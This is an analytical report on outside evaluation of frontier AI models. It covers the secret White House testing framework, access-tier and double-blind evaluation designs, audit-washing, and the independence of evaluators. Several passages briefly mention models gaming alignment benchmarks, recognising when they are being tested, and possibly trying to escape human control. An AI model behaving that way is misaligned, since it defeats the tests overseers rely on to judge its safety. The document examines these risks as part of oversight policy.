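On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete but would not disclose its contents. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that when asked about a document that the order had not classified, the official said the administration was not going to "broadcast" unclassified things to everyone. The official also gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, Reuters, 2026).

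Companies saw more than the public did. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended a briefing the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement, while the public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be.

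Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covered closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defined neither term clearly. It excluded open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the government's review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible.

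The public may learn only from the developer that a test has even taken place. According to Forlini, Google disclosed in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Without that disclosure, readers would have had no obvious way to find out.

### The fight over the documents

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many federal records. It sued four agencies on 1 September. It also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

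The White House science office released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of the content blacked out. Readers learned very little beyond the names of two senior officials who had taken part in the discussions.

On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates the government's computer security policy, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the records total only 60 pages. They include a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the refusal came despite an agreement between the two sides in September. The framework still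 seems to be unpublished.

The office withheld the seven pages under three exemptions in the Act. Exemption 1 covers classified national security information, Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, and Exemption 5 covers privileged internal material, such as advice given before a decision. The use of Exemption 1 is surprising because the official's remark in August implied the framework was unclassified. The document may contain a classified passage, or someone may have classified it later. Exemption 5 also seems an odd fit for a policy the administration had called complete and reviewed with companies.

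The office also claimed that it could not separate out any part of the records for release. Outsiders can't check this, but a judge can read the records in private and decide whether the exemptions apply.

### The government's reasons

The administration does not appear to have explained publicly why the whole framework must stay secret, beyond the official's remark and the legal exemptions. It has a much better case for hiding the benchmark. A realistic set of hacking tests can also serve as a guide to attacking American systems, and if the questions leaked, developers could train their models on them. Many in the government were worried about hazards at the time. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, connected a June directive to CAISI with growing concern that advanced models could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

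Officials could also argue that publishing parts of the framework would help thieves. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models could become a target for malicious actors. A description of how the government stores the models would make such an attack easier, and a list of trusted partners would show attackers which organisations have early access. Companies also have an interest in confidentiality, because government reviewers may ask about a model's design, training data and red-teaming results.

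These are good reasons to remove some names and technical details, but they less clearly justify withholding the definition of a covered model, the criteria for choosing partners or the legal basis for the programme.

### The objections

The people who want the framework published mostly accept that distinction. Protect Democracy told the court that it was seeking only the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants and the criteria for access, not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group sceptical of AI regulation, saw possible grounds for classifying the benchmark but none for hiding how the programme works. Brad Carson, who leads the pro-regulation group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that rules can restrain companies only if people outside the companies know them. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't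 work* quotes both men and notes that the White House had united both sides of the regulation debate against it.

Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to release the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objected on commercial grounds that the big companies have read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out. A start-up can't prepare for a review whose terms it has never seen. Some smaller firms did attend the August briefing, which weakens this objection a little.

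Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, makes the fullest case against the secrecy in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. He accepts that evaluators should withhold information that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. But he thinks that an outside evaluation is meant to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, and that a secret process cannot do this. People may suspect favouritism or incompetence if the government approves a model, and a political grudge if it blocks one. He also asks whether a company that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the resulting damage after the government had approved its model.

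A secret review can make a model safer if the government finds a flaw and the developer fixes it before launch, so Londoño goes too far when he concludes that a framework that raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. But a secret review gives the public very little reason to believe that any flaw was found and fixed.

Secrecy can also make the rules worse. Transformer, drawing on the leaked details, describes a possible flaw in the limits on employees' access during a review. A company that can't use its newest model internally while the government has it may keep running an older, less safe version. John Schulman, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, had pointed this out within days of the first reports. Other experts might find more problems if they could read all seven pages. People may also be confused about what the rules forbid. According to *The Many Open Questions*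 (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October whether developers may share their models with foreign governments, which could affect bodies such as the UK institute.

Some of the material could stay classified and still get an outside check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The public would still have to trust the assessors, but the NSA would no longer be checking its own work.

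### RUSI's access tiers

Developers that worry about theft can also control what evaluators do instead of refusing them access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out a way to do this. The paper was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The proposals cover outside companies and researchers who test closed models, but not government regulators.

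Their three tiers have the same names that Charnock and colleagues use: black-box, grey-box and white-box. But in RUSI's version, white-box access also covers training data and development documents, and activations count as grey-box instead of white-box. An evaluator who relied on RUSI's definition and was promised "grey-box access" could therefore expect to study activations, then find that the developer never meant to allow it. This mismatch supports Hurel and colleagues' view that the field should agree on common terms.

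They then divide access more finely into six types, which range from simple queries to the computers that run the model, and rate each type against seven risks:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities;
- manipulation of the model;
- bypassing of its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- compromise of an evaluator's login details;
- access that continues when it should have ended.

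The ratings let a developer match its precautions to the access it grants. An evaluator who can only send queries can't take the weights, so the developer doesn't need the controls it would use for someone with access to the model's files. Hurel and colleagues recommend general principles, such as giving evaluators only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date. They also assign each precaution to the developer, the evaluator or both. The severity ratings are expert judgements rather than measured rates of theft, and the authors expect to revise them.

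### Google's double-blind pilot

In August 2026 Google tried a technical way to protect both the model's weights and the test questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the test of a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks. Google's partners were Singapore's AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks.

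Normally, either the evaluator risks the developer logging the questions, or the developer risks the evaluator leaking the weights. In a double-blind evaluation, Google can't see the questions and the evaluator can't see the weights. In medicine, the term instead means that neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the real drug.

Google ran the test in Confidential Space, a secure computing environment on its own cloud service. A test in such an environment generally works like this:

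1. The developer encrypts the weights and the evaluator encrypts the questions. Each keeps its own key.
2. Both sides inspect and agree on the program that will run the test, including what information it may send out. They record the program's hash.
3. The program starts in a protected part of the computer. The hardware encrypts the memory there so that other software, and in principle the machine's operator, can't read it.
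4. The system produces an attestation, a signed statement that the environment is genuine and that a program with a particular hash is running in it.
5. Each side checks the attestation and releases its key only if the hash matches the agreed program.
6. The program decrypts the weights and questions, runs the model and sends out only the agreed results.

The attestation is evidence that the agreed program ran in a genuine protected environment. If the program also records a hash of the weights, both sides can later confirm which file it tested. The attestation is much better than a promise not to log the questions, because the evaluator can check the conditions before handing over its key.

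The evaluator still has to trust the hardware and the service that signs the attestation. Security researchers have defeated similar protections, often with physical access to the machine. In this pilot, the company that supplied the cloud service also owned the model.

An attestation also can't show that the questions are any good, and the public can't inspect confidential questions for flaws. If the model does unexpectedly badly, the evaluator can't show Google's staff the question that caused trouble without ending its secrecy. Testing in a secure environment therefore probably suits automated benchmarks better than long investigations that require evaluators and developers to work together.

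The attestation also does not establish that customers will get the same model. Google could test one set of weights and release another, or release the same weights with different tools and safeguards. Someone would have to compare the hash from the test with one from the public service to rule out a change of weights, and Google would have to provide a trustworthy way to obtain the second hash.

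## The case that visible scrutiny can replace evidence

The attestation in Google's double-blind pilot is good evidence that an agreed program ran on a protected computer. But if Google advertised the model as "verified with outside experts", many customers would take that as evidence that the model is safe. Some critics think much of outside evaluation works this way. They argue that expert panels, badges and named auditors can become tokens of objectivity, visible signs of impartial checking that people accept as evidence in themselves. The argument draws on two older books that aren't about AI, one on numbers and one on audits.

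### Porter on rules and distrust

The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), and again in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), that governments and some sciences rely heavily on calculation because people insist on impersonal rules when they do not trust one another's judgement. Members of a close-knit group can rely on reputation and unwritten knowledge, but strangers want explicit methods that leave an official or a scientist little room to cheat.

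One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that the benefits of a flood-control project exceeded its costs. At first its calculations could be loose, because the congressmen who oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts. But utility companies opposed to public electricity and railways opposed to canals sent representatives to hearings to attack the Corps's figures. A rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, calculated benefits differently, and the two reached contradictory results for a dam on the Kings River in California. The agencies fought over the dam for more than a decade, and uniform methods came to seem the only way to avoid another such fight.

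In Porter's account, the Corps adopted strict rules because powerful opponents challenged it, not because engineers naturally want to quantify everything. American accountants had a similar experience. In the 1920s and 1930s, some of their leaders argued that figures alone often mislead and that the public should rely on an accountant's interpretation. Regulators wanted standard categories and largely won. As a result, shareholders get audited figures that may be legal but misleading, usually without the auditor's opinion of whether the business is sound.

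The same theory would explain why AI developers facing public suspicion invite outside testers. It also suggests that if the tests become standardised, readers could lose the testers' assessment of the evidence. METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic was useful because METR could write that it agreed with the company's conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate, which a pass-or-fail certificate could not show.

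Porter does not regard the rules as a sham, however. The utilities and railways won few of their battles, but they made the Corps explain its methods. A published method gives outsiders something specific to attack, and the Corps then found it much harder to defend decisions that rested on its own discretion.

### Power on what auditors can check

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics (LSE), studied how auditing spread from company accounts into public services and other areas. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) traces this growth to political demands for accountability and control. According to an LSE summary of his research, governments increasingly supervised organisations through regulators and the organisations' own internal controls. Auditors who can't inspect everything an organisation does tend to check those controls instead.

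Power argues that organisations change to suit their auditors. They adopt performance measures partly to give auditors something to inspect, and those measures start to influence what the organisations do. A hospital, for example, can document its waiting times much more easily than the quality of its diagnoses. The audit mainly reassures people that somebody competent has looked, and it gives readers little information that would let them reach a different conclusion. Power thinks that people expect more from audits than auditors can deliver, and that audits can also damage the organisations they examine.

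This could happen in AI because an auditor can check whether a developer ran every test in its safety policy much more easily than whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Cotra notes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to measure whether a model behaves as intended, but that training may have taught the models to game them. An audit could correctly confirm all of those results even if the models had gamed the benchmarks.

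*AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) connects AI governance to this older research on measurement. People judged by a metric tend to pursue the metric instead of the goal behind it. With AI, evaluation awareness may add to the problem, because some models can infer the purpose of a test.

Critics wanted a better explanation of how the effects Power described persist and change. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) offers as an answer his later work on audit trails, the records an organisation creates so that someone can check it. His theory gives reasons to suspect an audit, but someone has to look at what the auditor did to establish that a particular audit is empty.

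### Audit-washing and verified claims

Audit-washing, a term modelled on greenwashing, means using a weak or narrow audit to make a company's practices look better than they are. This can happen even when every statement in the audit is true, if readers come away believing something broader.

Developers have an obvious motive to let visible scrutiny replace evidence. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), writing in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, observe that the companies that make and sell AI also play a large part in designing and promoting its evaluations. The results serve as marketing, a tool of governance and evidence for or against regulation. A developer can therefore use one favourable report to win customers and to persuade legislators that no new law is needed, even if the evaluator designed the test for neither purpose.

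*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) argues that cryptography can make this problem worse, even though it replaces a company's word with a proof. The paper examines technical methods for verifying specific claims about AI systems when outsiders have limited access. To build such a method, researchers have to turn a messy governance question into something a computer can check. The paper argues that they do this using shared, unexamined assumptions, and that the resulting fallacies leave loopholes for dishonest developers. People may then trust a developer because it passed verification, even though it did so by exploiting a loophole.

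Google's pilot illustrates the risk, although it did not involve cheating. The public wants to know whether the product is dangerous, and the attestation answers a much narrower question. Paris and colleagues still support verification, but they want researchers from other disciplines to help design it and non-technical checks to accompany the technical ones.

### Access without findings

In September 2026, after leading AI companies had promised to let outside evaluators into their operations, the Washington think tank Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, which asks how to ensure that such access produces useful results. Access gives an evaluator the chance to find something, but an announcement of access contains no findings. A company can still make that announcement on the first day and get much of the publicity it would get for a good result.

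Such announcements can also overstate the access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to embed independent evaluators with access like an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the four organisations OpenAI signed up in November and thought their investigations valuable. But Mowshowitz also judged that the arrangement fell short of the pledge, which a reader who saw only the word "embedded" would not have known.

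Evaluators have made similar complaints about their earlier work. Apollo Research wrote in September that existing outside access was insufficient for meaningful safety assessments. It added that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind July's break-in at Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was seeking deeper access, so it had an interest in making this argument. Still, developers had been listing outside tests in their system cards for years, and few readers of those lists would have guessed that one of the best-known testers considered outside access insufficient.

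### The charge that evaluators serve the companies

Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the Torchbearer Community, goes further in his essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, which the community's *Evaluating AI Capabilities* summarises. He argues that even a completely trustworthy warning matters only if someone has to act on it, and he sees no meaningful regulation that would stop or restrict a model because of an evaluation. He also says that evaluators depend on the companies for access, timing and the terms of their confidentiality agreements, and that people move between evaluators and companies.

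Alfour also thinks that evaluations put the burden of proof on the wrong side. He believes a developer should have to show that its research will not cause a catastrophe before continuing, whereas now it continues unless somebody else shows that a particular model is dangerous. UK AISI accepts that its tests cannot certify a system as safe, so a report that found no danger does not meet Alfour's standard. Such a report can look as if it does, and he argues that evaluators thereby give the companies free public relations.

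The first part of this argument is now less secure than it was. The European Union's code of practice, for example, requires access for outside evaluators. But that is a much weaker requirement than a duty to act on what they find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* uses public evidence of companies' responses to examine whether they act on findings voluntarily.

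The point about the burden of proof is only partly fair to evaluators. Where no law stops a developer from releasing a model, objectors would have to make their case whether or not evaluators existed. Alfour's argument therefore also depends on the claim that evaluations have drawn money, talent and political attention away from a law that would otherwise have had a better chance of passing. This may be true, but it is hard to test. Alfour advises ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and would benefit if donors moved their money from evaluation to lobbying.

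### From a narrow check to less demand for evidence

These criticisms fit together into a process with four steps:

1. An evaluator makes a narrow check, usually the one that its time, access and contract allow. For example, it spends a week testing one checkpoint for help with chemical weapons.
2. The developer, or a journalist, shortens the result to a label, such as "independently tested", with the evaluator's name or logo.
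3. Readers infer something broader from the label, for example that the model is safe in general.
4. Believing that the question is settled, they ask for less. A customer skips its own tests, or a legislator decides that a mandatory audit is unnecessary.

Nobody has to lie for this to happen. The evaluator may even have published a full list of limitations that was left out at the second step.

The first three steps have clear examples. For example, developers stretched GPQA scores into claims of graduate-level reasoning, and a news report applied METR's estimate for well-specified tasks to Anthropic's development in general. The ARC Prize badge could mislead in the same way if readers assumed that the academic panel had watched the test. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest catching such jumps by asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two.

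Some of the ten AI evaluation experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) said that policymakers have little time or technical background and often read reports only at a high level. The people who could demand stronger evidence may therefore be among those most likely to rely on the label.

There is much less evidence for the fourth step. In autumn 2026, greater access seems to have made specialists ask for more. Aswad (2026) questioned in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Huo (2026) reported doubts about the field's science and independence in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, just as Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with evaluators. But these are critics and reporters who follow the subject. Ordinary customers might have reacted differently, and measuring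 the effect would require knowing what they would have demanded if no evaluator had been involved.

### The expectations gap

Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what an audit provides and what the public thinks it provides. An auditor offers "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to affect an investor's decisions. Auditors test samples and do not promise to find every fraud, but many people believe that they do, or at least that they should.

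The gap has several causes, and each needs a different remedy. When readers expect what no auditor could deliver, clearer wording may help. When auditors could reasonably do more but the standards don't require it, the standards need to change. When auditors fail to meet existing standards, the remedy is inspections and penalties.

All of these occur in AI evaluation. Anyone who thinks a week of testing can prove a model harmless expects too much. Readers may also want to know how long the evaluator had, which would be easy to disclose, but few rules require it. And an evaluator that gives a model a poor harness and then reports a low score has done the job badly. Because the field has few agreed standards, it is often hard to tell whether a disappointed reader expected too much or the evaluator did too little. Evaluators and developers benefit from this ambiguity because they can blame any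 misunderstanding on the public.

Better wording has limits, since decades of carefully qualified opinions have not closed the gap in finance. An informed reader would know that AAL-1 is the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels, but someone who hears only that a company "passed an AI assurance audit" would not. The label itself should probably include both the level and the highest possible level.

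### Telling a token from a weak check

A weak check is not necessarily a token one. That depends mainly on whether an unfavourable result was possible, would have been published, and would have had consequences.

An unfavourable result can be impossible even if nobody rigged the test. The questions may be so hard that no current model could show the dangerous skill, or a safety test may be so easy that every model passes. Anthropic's staff survey came close to ruling out an unfavourable result, because its lowest answer was too broad to separate a serious risk from a negligible one.

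A weak check is worth a little more than a token. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 20% of new models have some dangerous capability, and that a weak check flags 30% of those models and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, 140 dangerous and 760 harmless ones pass, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 16% (140/900). A token passes every model and leaves the chance at 20%. But a reader who mistook the weak check for the earlier example's stronger test, which caught 80% of dangerous models, would put the chance at about 5%, and most of that confidence would be unjustified.

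If a developer commissions a single evaluation and publishes a truthful pass, the pass is equally informative whether or not the developer would have hidden a failure. But a developer that can hide failures can also try other evaluators. If it hires three to make the same weak check, and their errors are independent, a dangerous model has about a 97% chance of receiving at least one favourable report. If the developer publishes only that report, a reader who knows of the practice should put the chance of danger at 19.6%, almost the same as before the report.

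Knowing whether anything depended on an evaluation's result helps readers judge the oversight more than the result's accuracy. A test can be accurate and have no consequences, and a developer has less reason to game a test if no launch depends on it. But if a company advertises an evaluation as a safeguard, readers should be able to find out what an unfavourable result would have changed. "We would have delayed the release" is a stronger answer than "we would have considered the findings", provided someone can later check whether it was true.

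These questions give mixed answers for the arrangements described so far:

| Check | Could it go badly? | Would the public have learned of it? | Did anything depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, second round | Yes; three of the ten problems received no passing grade | Yes; entrants had agreed to publication | No launch; the models were already available |
| METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic | Yes; METR found the evidence inadequate | Probably; Anthropic had a veto, but people knew about the review | Not the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, already in use for months |
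| DEF CON's public contest | Yes; contestants won points for finding failures | Partly; the full report took months | No launch; the models were already on the market |
| The White House's testing framework | Presumably | Not reliably; the government publishes little | Possibly fixes before release |

None of these is purely a token. The first three could embarrass a developer in public but came too late to affect a launch. The government's review may have more influence on a model before release, but the public has the least reason to rely on it. A company that cited its participation as proof of safety would be using the review as a token, even if the government's testers had done excellent work.

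### What imperfect checks can build

Defenders of today's evaluations reply that nobody can begin with a mature audit. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* accepts that all model evaluations are flawed and warns against both trusting them and ignoring them. AI systems' capabilities have repeatedly surprised people who dismissed the evidence from evaluations. Defenders would therefore correct an exaggerated label but keep the test.

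Early checks also train people to carry out later ones. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that AI's capabilities are growing quickly but the capacity to verify them is not. Taylor, who established the American government's testing centre and now runs an AI company, wants public, standardised tests whose results people can interpret. People have to learn to write and run these tests, and a legislature that later makes audits compulsory will need auditors who already know the work. American drug regulation also developed gradually. A 1938 law required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe, but Congress didn't require them to show that the drugs worked until 1962.

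METR's agreements with Anthropic are some evidence that early arrangements can improve. In the spring of 2026, METR worked under a possible veto, and by the autumn it had the right to disclose when redactions affected important findings. It could hardly have known which terms to ask for without first working under worse ones.

Precedents can also set a low standard. If the first evaluators accept a week of access and a developer's control over publication, later ones may find it hard to insist on more, especially if the developer can choose someone less demanding. The drug rules were also legally binding and grew stricter partly because of public scandals, whereas a voluntary evaluation that reassured people could delay similar legislation for AI. The reply that limited evaluations lead to better ones is most convincing when an evaluator publishes its terms and can point to an improvement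 since its last evaluation. It is weaker when the evaluator has worked under the same restrictions for years.

### Audit Cards

Evaluators can also state the limits of a check prominently enough that readers are unlikely to mistake it for a stronger one. Staufer and colleagues propose an audit card, a structured summary that an evaluator could publish separately or within a system card. It covers six topics: who the auditors were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. For each topic, the evaluator should justify its choices and state its assumptions and limitations.

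They based the list on 25 earlier papers and used it to score 20 evaluation reports from October 2023 to February 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations. A report got 2 points for covering an item comprehensively, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for leaving it out.

| Item on the card | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the auditors evaluated | 1.25 |
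| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Justifications | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the auditors were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity (selection and payment of auditors) | 0.15 |

The reports were weakest on the facts readers would need to recognise a token evaluation. Only seven of the 20 gave any details of the evaluators' access and resources. Only three covered how the company had chosen the evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and even those mostly described the people hired to provide human baselines rather than the main auditors. Of 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks, only eight called for disclosures about integrity and only two for disclosures about access and resources.

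These scores are coarse, and evaluators have since become more open in some cases. For instance, METR's 2026 reports describe vetoes and redactions in detail. Staufer and colleagues also acknowledge that small evaluators may not have the time a card requires, and that readers can't easily verify its contents.

People could take an audit card itself as evidence that an evaluation was sound. Its scoring measures disclosure, not quality, so a report can get full marks for the item on review by admitting that nobody reviewed the work and explaining why. This is sensible for a reader who goes through the card, but a company could advertise that its evaluation "comes with a complete audit card" and rely on most people not to open it. A short statement of the main limitation next to the evaluator's name would be harder to overlook.

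That statement should include an expiry condition. Staufer and colleagues recommend that evaluators specify what would make their findings obsolete, such as substantial further training or a new use for the model. None of the 20 reports did this, so a developer could keep displaying an evaluator's name long after changing the system the evaluator tested.

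## Can evaluators be independent of those they test?

When Staufer and colleagues scored evaluation reports, the reports did worst on how the company had chosen and paid its evaluators. Readers need those facts to judge an evaluator's independence, which depends on four separate questions:

- Who chooses the evaluator, and who can end its work?
- Who pays it, in money or in other things it needs?
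- Who controls what it publishes?
- What personal and professional ties do its staff have to the developer?

An evaluator can be independent in one respect but not in another. A nonprofit may refuse all payment but need the developer's permission to publish, and a government body may have no obligations to developers but face pressure from politicians. Different kinds of dependence can also lead to different errors. An evaluator that hopes for more work from a developer may test less rigorously, while one that can't publish freely may find a serious problem that readers never hear about.

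### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have run an experiment on how pollution auditors behave when someone other than the company they audit chooses and pays them, but nobody seems to have run one on AI evaluators. The experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution each year and send the readings to the state regulator. Under this rule, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

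Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the regulator, they took 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly picked 233 for a new system. The other 240 carried on as before. The trial lasted two years, and the new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
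2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

The researchers also took their own measurements at plants under the old system, so they could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. Auditors under that system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit.

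Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful about the plants that had not hired them, so the terms of the job seem to have mattered more than the auditors' character.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, a modest change compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

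AI evaluators face a similar temptation, because developers choose them and can decline to invite them back. But the two kinds of audit differ in ways that affect how much of the result carries over:

| | Pollution audits in Gujarat | AI evaluations before release |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor measures | Physical quantities with standard methods | Capabilities, often with methods still in dispute |
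| What counts as too much | A legal limit | Usually the developer's own threshold |
| Repeating the measurement | Another team can visit the plant | Another team needs access to the same checkpoint |
| Supply of auditors | Many competing firms | A few specialists for each danger |
| After a bad result | The regulator can close the plant | The developer usually decides |

The size of the effect found in Gujarat almost certainly does not transfer to AI evaluation. Few people read a Gujarati plant's audit, whereas other researchers study METR's reports closely and would damage its reputation if they caught it inventing a number. Pressure on an AI evaluator is more likely to affect its effort and wording than to make it invent results. The evaluator might stop elicitation a week early or call a worrying result "inconclusive", and either choice would be hard to prove dishonest.

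The trial also changed several things at once, so it is only weak evidence for a reform that copies one of them. A central fund, for example, might achieve little without repeat tests. Repeat tests are probably the easiest part to copy in AI. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the first one's tests on the same checkpoint, and the first would not know beforehand which ones. The developer would have to give both evaluators access.

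The fall in pollution is the hardest result to reproduce in AI evaluation, because it depended on a regulator that could act on accurate readings. Most AI evaluators don't report to anyone with that power.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

The best-known dispute about payment in AI concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems with unpublished answers, which Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

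Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark did not know about its partnership with OpenAI. After a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong in January 2025, Epoch AI's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu replied that the contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He admitted that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

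OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and their solutions, though it had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI's score was genuine but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test. Epoch AI was still preparing a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, but many people who read about a 25% score on unpublished problems must have assumed that OpenAI had not seen those problems. A verbal promise gave them much less reason to believe the score than a held-out test set would have.

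The contract under which OpenAI paid for the benchmark also gave the company the questions and delayed the disclosure of its role. These terms may have been bigger problems than the funding, since good benchmarks are expensive and a developer has legitimate reasons to pay for one. If Epoch AI had published the terms in November, the contributors could have decided whether to take part, and readers could have judged the December score for themselves.

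### The promises of September 2026

These questions are more pressing for embedded evaluators, because they work beside the people they assess. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models.

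Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI promised "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Editorial independence means an evaluator can publish its findings without the developer's approval.

Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. But bank supervisors have legal powers, and the bank can't remove them. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff for the job.

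This objection is largely right about authority, but evaluators can still be useful because they can tell the public what they find. A company that removed them after a critical report would attract attention. That attention protects them only if people know that the evaluators are there and when they leave.

The AI Evaluator Forum set out its own conditions in a letter on 18 September, which The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes. It asked for:

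- the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as the company's own risk assessors have;
- unobstructed access to the board and other governing bodies;
- freedom to publish results;
- protection from coercion and retaliation;
- several evaluators at each company, with different specialities and points of view.

Dozens of people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Access to the board would matter most when an evaluator criticises the managers it deals with every day, because it could then report to the board without going through them. Having several evaluators would make it harder for a company to end all scrutiny by falling out with one.

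The forum's members include METR and AVERI, so some of the groups behind the letter stood to receive the access they demanded and had an interest in good terms. Their interest seems to match the public's, at least on publication and retaliation. Readers have less reason to accept the members' views on who is qualified to do evaluations.

### Fees, donations and free access

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic is paying Faculty, and according to a headline in The Next Web, Anthropic also said in its announcement that evaluation should not work this way.

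In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Faculty may well meet that standard, because one contract is tiny compared with Accenture's revenue. But the staff who run the contract may still want Anthropic to renew it. Accenture and Anthropic also announced a business partnership in December 2025, which gives Accenture another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. The company's openness about the fee helps readers but does not change Faculty's incentives.

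METR takes no payment for its evaluations. It is funded mainly by donations, has not accepted money from AI companies, and cannot take gifts from employees of the leading ones. It can afford these restrictions. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

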